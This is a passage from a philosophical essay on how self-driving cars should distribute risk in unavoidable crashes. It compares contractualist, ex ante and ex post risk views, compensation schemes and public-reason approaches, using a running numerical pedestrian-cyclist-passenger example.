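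This distinction suits software particularly well, because engineers justify a rule at one time and a car follows it at another. A planner can add up risks without contradiction if each road user, speaking only for themselves, had good reason to want it to. The hard part is finding a reason that the twenty pedestrians have and that P, who would be safer if the car didn't add up risks, can't outweigh.

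### Refusing to choose by numbers alone

Tobey Scharding, a business ethicist at Rutgers University, starts from Kant rather than Scanlon but is worried by the same cases. In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, Scharding (2020) considers crashes in which somebody is bound to die and the software determines who. Scharding compares the rules of killing fewer people, protecting passengers, showing equal concern for survival, and recognising everyone's interests, and defends the last. Scharding argues that killing a smaller group purely because it is smaller fails to respect its members' humanity, since it treats them only as the lesser quantity. A car that recognised everyone's interests would probably still kill fewer people, but not because of numbers alone.

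One such procedure is a weighted lottery. If a car had to kill either one person or five, it could spare the five with a probability of five-sixths. Most of the time fewer people would die, and the one person would have a real chance of surviving. But an average of two-thirds more of a life would be lost per crash than if the car always spared the five. It is much harder to say whether the one person's chance justifies that loss, and the five could object that the car sometimes kills them when it could have killed only one.

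Kant held that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents contractualism as an interpretation of that idea, in which treating people as ends means following principles they could not reasonably reject. So Scharding and Scanlon share a good deal, including the idea that a person who loses out from a decision deserves a justification beyond the total benefits and harms.

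Scharding and Scanlon differ over what can make the car's choice wrong. For Scharding, it matters why the car kills the smaller group. Scanlon denies that an agent's reasons generally affect whether an act is permissible. In one of his examples, a dying patient wants a drug that will relieve great pain but also cause death. If the doctor who gives it secretly hopes to inherit the patient's money, Scanlon thinks this reflects badly on the doctor but does not make it wrong to give the drug. Suppose two manufacturers sell cars that behave identically in every crash, but one's engineers compared the number of deaths while the other's considered each person's interests. Scanlon would permit both cars or neither. This seems the better view for regulating cars, because a pedestrian is affected by what a car does and can rarely find out what its engineers were thinking. Scharding's reasoning bears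 more on how a company should explain itself to a bereaved family.

### Crossing against the signal

The complaint table leaves out the fact that A and B stepped out against the signal. Scanlon rejects the "forfeiture view", on which they forfeited their objection by breaking the rule. He thinks a person's objection is weakened by having had a good enough opportunity to avoid the burden, whether or not they consciously decided to run the risk. Someone who has been told to collect theatre tickets by a certain time and forgets is responsible for missing the play, even though they never chose to miss it.

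Scanlon's main example concerns a city that has to remove hazardous waste. Moving it will release some dangerous chemicals, but leaving it would be worse. The officials put up barriers and warn everybody to stay indoors. One resident, whom later writers call Curious, hears the warnings, becomes fascinated, climbs over a barrier and damages her lungs. On Scanlon's account she has no valid complaint, because people have reason to want their safety to depend on their own choices and the officials did enough to make it so.

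Critics reply that the warnings harmed Curious, who would have stayed at home if she had never heard of the waste. If the officials could have moved it in secret with fewer injuries, Curious would have been safer, though no one would have had a chance to protect themselves. Contractualists answer that objections have to be generic. People in general have reason to want control over the risks they face, and to object to officials who hide a danger because they don't trust the public with the information.

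A working pedestrian signal gives people that kind of control. If A and B could see the signal and it would have let them cross after a reasonable wait, their objection to BRAKE is weaker. If it was faulty or gave slow walkers too little time to cross, the city hadn't done enough, and A and B's objection keeps its full strength.

This makes the judgement easier for a car than it is on Kauppinen's account, which depends on what the pedestrians could have known and why they crossed. A planner can't tell whether A was reckless or lost in thought. For Scanlon it may not need to, since A had the same opportunity either way. The judgement depends mostly on the state of the crossing, which engineers and city officials can examine long before anyone steps into the road. Small children are an exception, because a signal gives very little protection to someone too young to understand it.

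With the original numbers, discounting A's and B's complaints changes nothing, because BRAKE already has the lowest figure. The discount would matter if braking gave each of them a 0.60 chance of death. The largest complaints would then be 0.60 against BRAKE, 0.49 against BARRIER and 0.45 against CYCLE LANE, so the car would swerve towards C. If having had a fair chance to wait reduced A's and B's complaints by more than a quarter, the car would brake instead. But Scanlon gives no figure for the discount, so an engineer would have to defend one on other grounds.

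### Computing the test

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues have tried to make Scanlon's comparison precise enough for a machine. They use ASPIC+, a formal method for building arguments from premises and rules and determining which ones survive attacks from the others. Their main example is a household robot, though they briefly mention self-driving cars.

The designer starts with a proposition, a list of values and the people an action affects. Each person gives the proposition a weight for each value, according to how strongly it promotes or violates that value from their point of view. Only reasons whose weight reaches a set minimum enter the discussion, each as a premise that belongs to one person and one value.

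Rules then turn premises into arguments for or against the action. They also exclude illegitimate objections. If an action will physically harm one person, the rules shouldn't let anyone else object on the grounds of that harm, however much they care about it. Facts, such as who owns a piece of information, are separate premises that nobody can challenge.

In the worked example, a robot knows that one member of a household has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another member, such as the smoker's partner. The smoker gives privacy a weight of 3. The partner gives autonomy a weight of 2, since knowing would allow better-informed choices. Both weights reach the limit of 2, so both reasons count. The robot keeps quiet because the smoker's argument, with the higher weight, defeats the partner's.

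Only the weights of the two opposing arguments matter, so any number of weaker arguments would still lose to a stronger one. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues prefer this to an earlier method, which accepted a conclusion only if it followed from every person's separate point of view. In their example, a self-driving car must either run over a pedestrian or turn and get scratched. The pedestrian has a very strong argument for turning, and the car's owner has a weak one against it. Comparing the two directly gives the obvious answer, which is to turn, whereas the earlier method might support neither action.

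The running case is harder to fit into the framework. The framework evaluates one action at a time, so a designer might first consider whether the car should leave its lane for the barrier. P has an argument against this and A has one for it. On a coarse scale that gives the top weight to any risk of death above 0.30, the two arguments would have equal weight and defeat each other, leaving the car without a verdict. Twenty pedestrians would produce twenty arguments, none strong enough to break the deadlock, because the framework has nothing like Scanlon's tie-breaking argument. On a finer scale, P's 0.49 would defeat each pedestrian's 0.40 separately, so the problem of numbers remains on either scale.

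Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit, among other limits, that people could exaggerate their weights to make their arguments win. If a car's owner gave the paintwork a weight of 5 and the pedestrian gave survival a weight of 4, the car would hit the pedestrian. Scanlon avoids this problem by judging how strong a reason anyone in that position would have, and no one has reason to care that much about paint. The framework uses generic values but lets individuals set the weights, which seems to give up part of that defence. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that, in practice, designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from the context. That would stop the owner from cheating, but the designers would then have made the moral comparison before the program ran.

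They also acknowledge that the link between an argument's weight and reasonable rejection is still informal. A program can establish that 3 is greater than 2, but that doesn't show that someone with an objection of strength 2 would be unreasonable to press it. Working out which arguments survive can also take a lot of computation in the general case, which is a poor fit for a planner that makes a new trajectory every half second. They suggest building only the arguments that a situation calls for, perhaps with a language model. For cars, running the whole analysis at the design stage would probably be more useful, since a regulator could then read each argument and see which objections outweighed which.

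### Dogs, toddlers and parked cars

Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another. A dog that runs into the road can't assess or reject a principle, so it seems to have no objection to a rule that lets cars hit it. If the dog has an owner, the owner has an objection, but a stray has no owner to object.

Scanlon offers two replies. One is that duties to animals may belong to another part of morality, which his theory doesn't describe. An engineer would then have to find the rule for dogs elsewhere and decide how to combine it with the rules for people. The other is to imagine a trustee who objects on the animal's behalf. The trustee could say that a moment's discomfort for passengers is minor compared with a dog's death. Utilitarians find this too roundabout, since they think hitting a dog is bad because of what happens to the dog, whatever anyone might say on its behalf.

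Toddlers raise the same difficulty. Suikkanen reports the objection that only people who are able to object can have a reason to object, which would exclude infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Any acceptable rule for cars must treat them as full members of the group it protects. Letting trustees object on their behalf seems the best answer, and it is more natural here than for animals because parents and guardians already speak for children in much of ordinary life.

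Damage to property is easier to include, since the owner of a parked car has a personal objection to a dent, though a weak one. Because complaints don't add up, a thousand dented cars can't outweigh one broken arm. But objections about property also depend on who is entitled to what, and those entitlements must themselves be justified. C's complaint about CYCLE LANE likewise depends partly on the traffic rules that put C there. Scanlon allows people to hold other principles fixed while they examine one of them, so C can rely on those rules when the subject is crashes. If the subject were how the city divides its streets, C would have to defend the cycle lane against drivers who wanted the space.

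Thomas Nagel has doubted whether there are always principles that no one could reasonably reject. His example was world poverty, where any principle may demand too much from the rich, as they see it, or offer too little to the destitute. The problem looks at least as serious in a crash. Each trajectory in the running case gives somebody at least a 0.40 chance of death, and that person might reasonably find the risk intolerable. A contractualist can reply that objections are comparative, so a person's objection fails if every alternative is worse for someone else. That reply works when one objection is clearly stronger. But if braking would give A, who ignored a signal, a 0.40 chance of death, and hitting the barrier would give P, who chose to travel by car, a 0.50 chance, reasonable people could disagree about whose objection is stronger, and the test gives them no way to settle it.

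### Whether contractualism replaces pluralism

Scanlon accepts much of what value pluralists believe. He counts injury, broken assurances, unfair treatment and loss of control as grounds for objecting to a rule, and he doesn't derive them from one underlying good. But he gives a single account of wrongness, which is that wrong acts are those nobody can justify to the people they affect.

Some pluralists find this too simple. They say hitting C would be wrong for two independent reasons: C couldn't accept a rule that allowed it, and it would hurt C. Cases like the stray dog give this some support, because the suffering there seems to count against an act without any appeal to justification. Scanlon can agree about the dog and still hold that people have a special kind of complaint against one another. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what explains why an act is wrong, and an engineer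 could leave it unresolved.

Contractualism does more than arrange a pluralist's values. Suikkanen argues that, for every plausible view of which acts are right, someone could construct a version of contractualism that agrees with it in every case. If so, the general framework excludes almost nothing, but any particular version excludes a good deal. Scanlon's excludes appeals to total harm. A follower of Ross may hold that eight expected deaths outweigh one-half of an expected death, and let that decide the case of the twenty pedestrians, but a follower of Scanlon can reach the same answer only by showing that a single pedestrian has a strong enough personal reason to want the car to count the others.

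## Agreeing to risks before anyone knows who will be hurt

A pedestrian might find that reason by thinking about the rule before any crash happens. If twenty pedestrians are in the road, 22 people are at risk, including the passenger P and the cyclist C. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 22 would face about a 0.36 chance of death if the car braked and a 0.02 chance if it steered into the barrier, so they would want the car to count everyone. P might accept this argument the day before the trip but would have strong reason to object once in the car with the barrier ahead.

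Contractualists have to decide when people may raise their objections to a rule. They can judge the rule ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows whom it will harm, or ex post, by the harms that people end up suffering.

### The dilemma about risk

The philosopher Aaron James discussed the choice between these views in a 2012 article, *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. Both views seem to have problems. To use invented numbers, suppose a country of a million people is considering a higher speed limit that would save each person five hours a year and cause one extra death a year.

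If people can object ex post, once it is known who was harmed, whoever dies has a far stronger objection than anyone who would lose five hours to a lower speed limit. The same is true of each further reduction in the limit, as long as cars still kill somebody and slower traffic costs other people only time. On this view, almost any traffic policy would fail the test, because "complaints of death will always carry the day" (James, quoted in Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*).

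If people can object only to their prospects, the higher limit passes easily. Each person faces an extra one-in-a-million chance of death. For someone with forty years left to live, that is an expected loss of about 21 minutes, in return for five hours. But an economist who simply added up everyone's gains and losses would approve the limit for the same reason. If each of *N* people gains *b* and has a 1/*N* chance of losing *D*, each of them comes out ahead when

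*b* > *D*/*N*, which is the same condition as *Nb* > *D*.

The second inequality means that the total gain exceeds the one large loss. Contractualists refused to let millions of television viewers outweigh Jones in the transmitter room, yet here many small savings of time outweigh a death once everybody shares it as a risk. Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), thinks contractualists cannot avoid such aggregation. She argues that ordinary risky conduct creates a conflict between freedom of action and freedom from expected harm, and that only principles that add up gains and losses across people can regulate it.

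James prefers the ex ante view and denies that it leads all the way to cost-benefit analysis. Most people think that ambulances may break ordinary traffic rules, although this puts everyone on the road at slightly greater risk. James says we can justify this exemption without appealing to the total number of lives saved. Each person has a good chance of needing an ambulance one day, so the exemption is good for each of them.

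James and the economist agree about ambulances because nearly everyone is in much the same position. They can disagree when the risk is concentrated. Suppose a city can either rebuild one junction, which would lower one regular cyclist's lifetime chance of dying there from 0.20 to 0, or calm traffic everywhere, which would lower a million residents' chances of death by one in 100,000 each. Calming traffic would save ten lives on average and rebuilding the junction a fifth of a life, so the economist calms traffic. An ex ante contractualist compares the cyclist's reduction of 0.20 with each resident's reduction of 0.00001 and rebuilds the junction.

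So the ex ante view doesn't always reduce to cost-benefit analysis, though many people will prefer the cost-benefit answer in this example. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the same tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits people's intuitions in many such cases, but concludes that it may not fit all of them and may be only part of an ethics of risk.

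### The argument for cars that minimise harm

Alexander Hevelke and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin are associated with an ex ante argument about self-driving cars. A regulator adopts a crash rule long before any particular crash, when nobody knows who will be in the car, crossing the road or cycling past. A rule that minimises casualties lowers each person's chance of becoming one, so it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people who later die because of it. Since the rule also gave those people their best chance of staying alive, it doesn't sacrifice them for the others.

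If everybody has an equal chance of being P, A, B or C in the running case, everybody will accept BARRIER, which has the lowest average risk.

The arithmetic is the same as in Harsanyi's equal-chance reasoning, but this argument relies on risks that people actually face instead of a veil of ignorance. It therefore has a better answer to Dworkin's complaint about hypothetical contracts, because although P may never have agreed to the rule, even in imagination, the rule made P safer on every earlier day.

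Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, considers several worries about programming a car to minimise the number and severity of injuries. Such programming might treat victims as mere instruments, raise the risk for particular groups, create bad incentives or be unfair. The ex ante argument deals well with the first worry, because the programming trades nobody's safety for a benefit they don't share. It deals with the second only if no group's risk goes up.

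### Frick's vaccines

Johann Frick published the best-known defence of ex ante contractualism in 2015. In his main example, a million children will all die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child, independently of the others, a 999-in-1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a one-in-1,000 chance of death. With the second vaccine, about a thousand children will almost certainly die. Rüger also uses this example to contrast the two views in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018).

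Frick thinks it is right to use the second vaccine, and most parents would surely choose it for their own child. An ex post contractualist seems forced to choose the first, because death is much worse than a limp and some child is practically certain to die if the second is used. Frick replies by imagining that the children are treated one at a time. If there were only one child, nobody would hesitate to use the second vaccine. Repeating that justified act for each child can't make the whole series unjustified, even though the series makes a death nearly certain.

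He contrasts this with a vaccine that would protect 999,000 children completely but is known to be useless for a particular thousand because of their genes. About as many children would die, but each of the thousand could object to certain death. Frick thinks choosing this vaccine would be wrong, and that his view explains why, since it depends on whether each child had a fair prospect and these thousand had none.

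Rüger rejects both parts of this. He objects that Frick's view lets aggregation back in. The inequality for the speed limit helps to show this, because adding up one person's possible futures gives the same answer as adding up everyone's actual futures. Frick can reply that the sum covers only one person's possible futures, and that a person is entitled to weigh their own chances against one another. This reply is fair when a parent chooses for a child, but it explains less convincingly why the total stops mattering when the risks are unequal.

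Rüger also rejects Frick's priority for identified people over unidentified ones. This priority looks particularly odd when applied to software, because an operator could turn an identified passenger into an unidentified one by deleting the booking. P's objection to the barrier surely doesn't depend on whether the company has P's name on file.

### When the car starts to steer

A company that provides 26 million rides a year can be confident that its cars will eventually kill somebody. Sophia Reibetanz, who defended the ex post view in 1998, argued that if a principle will foreseeably harm someone, that person's complaint should reflect "the full magnitude of the harm or benefit", even if nobody can yet identify that person. Frick's series of single vaccinations is a good reply. Applied to driving, it implies that if one careful trip is justifiable to everyone it endangers, a million should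 be too.

A different objection concerns rules whose victims become known before anyone harms them. Everybody might accept Harris's survival lottery ex ante, since it improves each person's chances. But the doctors still have to kill a particular healthy person, who by then can no longer gain anything from the lottery. Frick considers a similar scheme, in which the authorities choose people at random for lethal medical experiments. He rejects it by requiring that, when a rule is carried out in stages, each stage be justifiable to each person given what is known at that stage.

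This test defends the ex ante view against the lottery case, but it weakens the argument about cars. By the time the car starts to steer, P is the passenger and A and B are in the road. If we compare their objections one against one, P now has the strongest, so steering into the barrier fails the test at that stage. Frick's defence of ex ante reasoning therefore doesn't support a car that always minimises harm.

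A defender of the argument could say that there is no later stage, because the engineers act only once and the car only follows their instructions. But the survival lottery would be no better if a machine picked the donors and operated on them without further instructions. The operator also decides every day to leave the rule in place, since it can change the software overnight.

A better reply is that if the company publishes its rule, P can read it and decide not to ride. If P rides anyway, P has accepted the risk of the barrier in return for a safe trip, unlike the healthy person picked in the lottery. This reply works fairly well for adults who have other ways to travel, but hardly at all for a child whose parents booked the ride. It supports BARRIER, which puts the whole risk on the passenger, but it can't support CYCLE LANE, because C never booked a ride and so didn't accept the risk.

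### People who never ride

The ex ante argument also works only if everyone has roughly the same exposure to risk, and they don't. The table shows how people's chances of death in an emergency like the running case would vary with how they usually travel.

| Person | BRAKE | BARRIER | CYCLE LANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be P, A, B or C | 0.2025 | **0.125** | 0.1425 |
| Always the passenger | **0.01** | 0.50 | 0.02 |
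| Equally likely to be A, B or C, never the passenger | 0.267 | **0** | 0.183 |
| Passenger half the time, pedestrian half the time | 0.205 | 0.25 | **0.035** |
| Always the cyclist | **0** | **0** | 0.45 |

Someone who rides everywhere wants the car to brake, but someone who never rides wants it to hit the barrier. Each rule is in some people's interest and against other people's, so harm minimisation is not best for everybody.

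Even the agreement on BARRIER among people with equal chances could break down if those chances changed slightly. Someone who was the passenger in a quarter of these emergencies would choose BARRIER, but someone who was the passenger in between about 28 and 89 per cent of them would do better with CYCLE LANE. People who walk and ride in cars but never cycle would prefer CYCLE LANE if they were the passenger in more than about a tenth of the emergencies. In a town where most people travel this way, a vote based on self-interest would send the cars towards the few who cycle.

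An ex ante contractualist can compare the strongest objection to each option rather than take a vote. The result depends on how finely the engineer divides people up. With only two groups, those who always ride and those who never do, the largest complaints are 0.267 against BRAKE, 0.49 against BARRIER and 0.183 against CYCLE LANE, so the car swerves into the cycle lane. If the engineer separates the people who never ride into pedestrians and cyclists, the complaints become 0.40, 0.49 and 0.45, and the car brakes. The finer division is clearly better here, because the coarser one averages C's risk with that of people who have little to fear from the swerve. But an engineer who kept dividing would eventually reach individuals with their own routes and habits, and would return to the one-against-one comparisons that made the number of people affected irrelevant.

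The ex post view is more useful here than James's dilemma suggests. Endörfer argues that it need not forbid every risky practice, because in many cases people will suffer comparable harms whatever the rule is. If speeding ambulances kill one person but slow ones would let two patients die, people on both sides can complain of losing their lives, and Scanlon's tie-breaking argument supports the rule with fewer deaths. Across a hundred emergencies like the running case, every policy would have victims with the same complaint. Hitting the barrier would kill the fewest people, so the tie-breaking argument supports BARRIER, however unequal people's exposure to risk was beforehand.

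That improves on breaking ties within a single crash, where the strongest complaints are almost never equal. But it still relies on an argument that Otsuka thinks brings in the combined claims of a group. It also depends on treating the deaths as foreseeable. Endörfer's standard is that at least one person is almost certain to suffer the harm, which he equates with each of *n* people facing a chance of about 1/*n*. But if the risks are independent, those odds give only a 63 per cent chance that anyone suffers it. Braking in a single emergency carries a similar risk, about a 64 per cent chance that somebody dies. An ex post contractualist might therefore discount the complaints in a single crash and have the car brake, but count them in full for the fleet and have every car hit the barrier. Since engineers write one rule for the whole fleet, the fleet seems the right thing to judge.

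### Sharing the safety of self-driving cars

Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* focuses on the years in which self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Self-driving cars can use far more information in a split second than a person can, so if manufacturers program them to put their occupants first, they will effectively shift danger onto everyone else.

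In one of Berkey's cases, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers has swerved into the path of a self-driving car on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 per cent chance of going over the cliff. If the car steers into the rock wall, its one occupant has a 10 per cent chance of dying and the bus will almost certainly be safe. Protecting the car's occupant would therefore result in about 28 expected deaths instead of 0.1. The car might not touch the bus, so crash figures could record the accident as one that didn't involve a self-driving car.

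Berkey's principle is that cars should distribute the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm is one such reason, even if not everyone benefits. His principle therefore avoids the fault in Geisslinger's equality term, which can make a planner endanger the safest person without benefiting anyone. Berkey expects equalising risk and minimising harm to conflict only rarely, because people can't usually predict where they will be in a crash, so a rule that minimises harm tends to equalise their prospects. He mentions one exception, in which somebody regularly drives a road in only one direction and minimising harm there tends to endanger traffic going that way.

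That is plausible for the occupants of vehicles, who are mostly in similar positions relative to one another. The running case suggests that it is less plausible for pedestrians and cyclists. If the barrier gave P a 0.60 chance of death, minimising harm would send every car towards C, and someone who cycled to work would face that risk in C's position every day.

Berkey thinks pedestrians and cyclists may deserve more than an equal share of safety. Pedestrians put nobody at risk just by using the road, and cyclists put others at only a small risk, whereas people who travel by car introduce a serious danger for their own benefit. He suggests that it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even if this is the only way to protect several occupants. He doesn't defend this in detail, and it is somewhat at odds with the priority he gives to reducing total harm. But it explains a part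 of C's complaint that the ex ante argument leaves out, which is that C bears a risk that other people created and from which only they gain.

Berkey would accept that riders deserve more of the safety they create by giving up driving if everybody could afford to switch. People who kept driving would then be choosing to impose a greater risk on others, much as drivers do compared with pedestrians. But he expects the first owners of self-driving cars to be mostly rich, so a rule that favoured occupants would move risk from them to people who could only afford an ordinary car. Berkey acknowledges that shared cars could narrow this gap, and Waymo may do so by selling rides instead of cars. That doesn't help people who live outside its service area or can't pay the fare every day.

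Manufacturers could also argue that people outside the car have no grounds for complaint, because even a self-driving car that puts its occupants first endangers them less than a human driver does. Suppose that D, who goes everywhere by car, and F, who never uses one, each have a ten in a million chance of dying on the road each year when humans drive. Cars that protect their occupants might lower the risk to two in a million for D and six in a million for F, while cars that minimise harm might lower it to three in a million for both.

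Both people gain from either fleet. Berkey agrees that allowing the cars that favour D would be better than keeping human drivers, if those were the only options. But he denies that a gain over the present is enough to justify a rule when another would do at least as much good and share it more fairly. On the invented figures, F's risk is three in a million higher with the first fleet than with the second, while D's is only one in a million higher with the second than with the first, so F has the stronger complaint. The manufacturer's argument would succeed only if buyers refused the fairer cars, and Berkey thinks companies should try to persuade them that those cars are still much safer than driving.

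Berkey thinks each company has an obligation not to be the first to sell cars that prioritize their occupants, but he doubts that many will refrain. Once one company has done so, he thinks it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because if they refused, customers would buy from the first company and nobody outside the cars would be any safer. A law that bound all companies at once would remove this excuse, and Berkey says it would be the ideal solution.

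### Paying the people who are hurt

Companies could also offer money to people who bear the risk without riding in the cars. Endörfer examines this with an example from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, and he loses his left arm to a piece of debris from an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from them, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Kumar thinks they could still accept air travel if airlines took due care and compensated anyone they injured.

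Endörfer argues that an ex ante contractualist can't explain the second condition. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. The airlines could pay that amount to each victim, or they could pay everybody under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. Under either scheme, each person's expected payment is 50 cents and the airlines' expected cost is $5 million. A risk-neutral person who considered only their prospects would have no reason to prefer the first scheme, and would choose the second if the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar. Yet after Jeb lost his arm, it would be callous to deny him compensation because he had already received 50 cents.

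Most people aren't neutral about risk. Half a million dollars is worth more to a farmer who can no longer work than to a million healthy people who split it, so at equal cost most people would sensibly choose the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, such as $10,000, would still persuade them to give it up. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, which is 20,000 times as much as compensating the victims, and the passengers who had to pay could reasonably object. But a few dollars each might be enough, and that would cost each passenger little. Endörfer is probably right that the ex ante view makes Jeb's claim depend too much on what people would have accepted for it beforehand.

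The ex post view explains the claim more directly. Jeb can reject a rule that leaves him without an arm and without help, but his objection largely disappears if the airlines make him as well off as he would have been without the injury. Compensation doesn't excuse everything, however. Endörfer imagines a principle that would let people fire a nearly full revolver at someone's legs if they paid afterwards. The victims could reject that principle because of how it treats them, however much they were paid.

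A compensation scheme of this kind looks affordable for self-driving cars. If one ride in a million injured somebody outside the car, paying each victim $500,000 would add 50 cents to the average fare. The operator could pay without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault, and the money would come from those who benefit from the rides. C would then have a much weaker objection to a rule that left C with a broken leg.

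No payment can compensate C for being killed. Endörfer accepts that the ex post view forbids a practice that will foreseeably kill people if nobody would suffer comparable harm without it. He suggests that perhaps planners shouldn't route flights over people's homes. Self-driving cars are easier to justify than his aeroplanes because the human drivers they replace also kill people. An operator can tell a victim's family that any other policy would have led to at least as many deaths.

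In the running case, the operator could give that answer for BARRIER but not for CYCLE LANE, since C's family could point out that the barrier would have killed fewer people. If the barrier gave P a 0.60 chance of death, the operator could give it for CYCLE LANE too, because CYCLE LANE would cause 57 deaths in a hundred emergencies and BARRIER would cause 60. C's family might accept the arithmetic and still ask why people who only cycled past should die for the sake of three fewer deaths among people who chose to ride.

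## Justifying the rules to people who disagree

C's family could get several answers to that question. A utilitarian might say that three lives are worth saving no matter whose they are, and a contractualist might say that nobody should have put C at risk. Each answer depends on a theory that the family may have good reasons to reject. But they all use the same roads, and a car can follow only one set of rules at a time.

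Rawls thought that people who are free to think for themselves will normally reach different conclusions about morality and religion, so this disagreement, which he called reasonable pluralism, is likely to last. If a government waited for philosophers to agree before regulating self-driving cars, the cars would stay on the road unregulated indefinitely.

### Whether the problem is moral or political

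Himmelreich thinks that a society writing rules for cars faces a social choice and needs a compromise between people with different values. In his view, philosophers have mostly asked the wrong kind of question, because they use trolley cases to ask what one person should do. He gives the example of eating meat. Even if everybody agreed that it was wrong, they would still have to decide how to regulate it, and they might think that a private company had no authority to do so. By the same reasoning, even a manufacturer that had proved BARRIER right would still need authority to impose it on P.

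Surveys don't provide that authority either. People disagree about how to resolve disagreements, and majority opinion can't settle whether a majority may force everyone else to comply. Himmelreich suggests that passengers might set some driving parameters, and that companies should open decisions about people's safety to regulators, stakeholders or the public. Letting passengers set parameters has the same problem as Contissa and colleagues' knob, since most driving parameters also affect people outside the car.

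Keeling agrees that a rule for cars needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. In social choice theory, a procedure turns everyone's preferences into a collective ranking, so the preferences alone determine the result. If programming cars were only a social choice, a society whose members wanted cars to spare the rich would have no reason to reject that rule. Keeling thinks its immorality would be a reason to reject it, however many people wanted it. He also doubts that the public objects to moral arguments in law, since the best arguments for punishing theft and murder are partly moral and most people accept those laws.

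Murder is an easy case, though, because it is wrong under nearly every moral theory. The theories have different implications for BRAKE and BARRIER, and a citizen whose theory is rejected can fairly ask why someone else's should become law.

### Starting from what citizens share

In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) look for a position between Himmelreich's and Keeling's. On one reading, Himmelreich cares only whether people accept a rule, while Keeling judges rules by a moral theory that many citizens reject. Brändle and Schmidt want to justify rules by public reason, which means arguing only from premises that all reasonable citizens can share. These premises are still moral. Rawls called the agreement on them an overlapping consensus, because people can support the same premise for different reasons. A Kantian may hold that, because persons have dignity,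 nobody should treat a person as an object. A utilitarian may support the same principle in politics because a society that follows it will be happier overall.

Their method, which Rawls called full reflective equilibrium, has four steps:

1. Find out which relevant commitments citizens actually share. This takes sociology as well as philosophy, and existing law is a good place to look.
2. Fit the commitments together and see where they conflict. For example, people may believe in a right to mobility and also believe that nobody has a right to impose a serious health risk on others.
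3. Revise the commitments until they agree. Any of them may change, so this step produces several rival systems.
4. Choose the system that is most plausible as a whole. A rule for cars is justified if it belongs to that system, though new experience can reopen the matter.

A self-driving car might move over to give a cyclist more room, even though this slightly raises its own risk of hitting an object. Some citizens will support this because the cyclist would suffer worse injuries in a collision. Others will think it fair because the car's user brought the speed and weight that make a collision dangerous. Brändle and Schmidt would include both reasons in the system, where citizens would balance them against other concerns, such as efficient transport.

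There are two main arguments for choosing rules that citizens would endorse if they thought through their own convictions. The first is that such rules are more stable than a mere compromise between opposing groups, which lasts only until one group gains power. People have their own reasons to keep a rule that fits their sense of justice, and engineers and companies also need that stability. The second is that living under such rules respects citizens' political autonomy.

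Brändle and Schmidt set Rawls's original position aside. People can argue within public reason without it, and nobody knows whether the citizens of a given country accept it as a fair way to choose rules. Leben therefore can't assume that the public shares the starting point of his algorithm.

In the running case, a utilitarian wants BARRIER, and a follower of Leben or Scanlon wants BRAKE. They all reject CYCLE LANE, so they could agree on a rule that forbids it. But the utilitarian agrees only because of the numbers in this case, and would switch to CYCLE LANE if the barrier gave P a 0.60 chance of death. Brändle and Schmidt want people to accept a rule for the right reasons, so the utilitarian would have to support protecting lawful bystanders even when that leads to more deaths. Only some rule-utilitarians would do so.

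The fourth step is the hardest. Two people can share every commitment but weigh them differently, so they may disagree about which system is most plausible. Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge that it is easy to misjudge how other citizens weigh their commitments, and they call for empirical research. However, research may only confirm the disagreement, as Geisslinger's survey of weights did.

### When citizens share very little

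Brändle and Schmidt expect citizens to agree on more principles in some societies than in others. Where they agree on many, they may be able to justify quite specific rules, such as one requiring a car in a dilemma to keep its direction unless swerving would significantly reduce the risk to the worst-off party. In the running case, both alternatives to BRAKE would raise the highest individual risk, so the car would brake.

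For societies whose citizens agree on little, Brändle and Schmidt describe a stopgap of holding self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. A car could then impose whatever risks legislation and the courts already let people impose. They see two drawbacks. Traffic law relies on human abilities, such as anticipatory driving, that engineers find hard to turn into code. The stopgap would also waste an opportunity, because a car could follow better rules than any human driver can. But the second drawback applies only if citizens could agree on the better rules, and the stopgap is meant for societies in which they can't.

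Even the stopgap needs some agreement, because regulators have to decide how good a driver the car must match. If citizens can't agree on that, or on whether self-driving cars are permissible at all, Brändle and Schmidt think the result might be a ban. They imagine a Kantian who can't in good conscience use cars with utilitarian programming. As such cars replaced other transport, the Kantian would lose the ability to travel, and nobody could justify this to them. But a ban would also need a justification, because human drivers would keep killing people whom safer cars might have saved. Those people's families could ask why one group's moral objections had kept the cars off the road.

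### The ends of a political community

In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez break more sharply with moral theory. They distinguish the moral question, in which a person asks "What shall I do?" about other people's interests for those people's own sake, from the political question of what "we" should do about our ends and the means we have to achieve them. A driver whose brakes have failed faces the moral question, or perhaps only the question of how to survive, while legislators who regulate software face the political one.

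On this view, good political decisions serve a community's ends, such as order, wellbeing, freedom and justice, as that community ranks them. Legislators should treat citizens' moral convictions as social facts that affect which policies will work, but they don't have to add up everyone's preferences about each rule, as a social choice approach would require. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues would have all the self-driving cars in a territory follow common rules, as if they were a single fleet, rather than let each buyer pick an algorithm.

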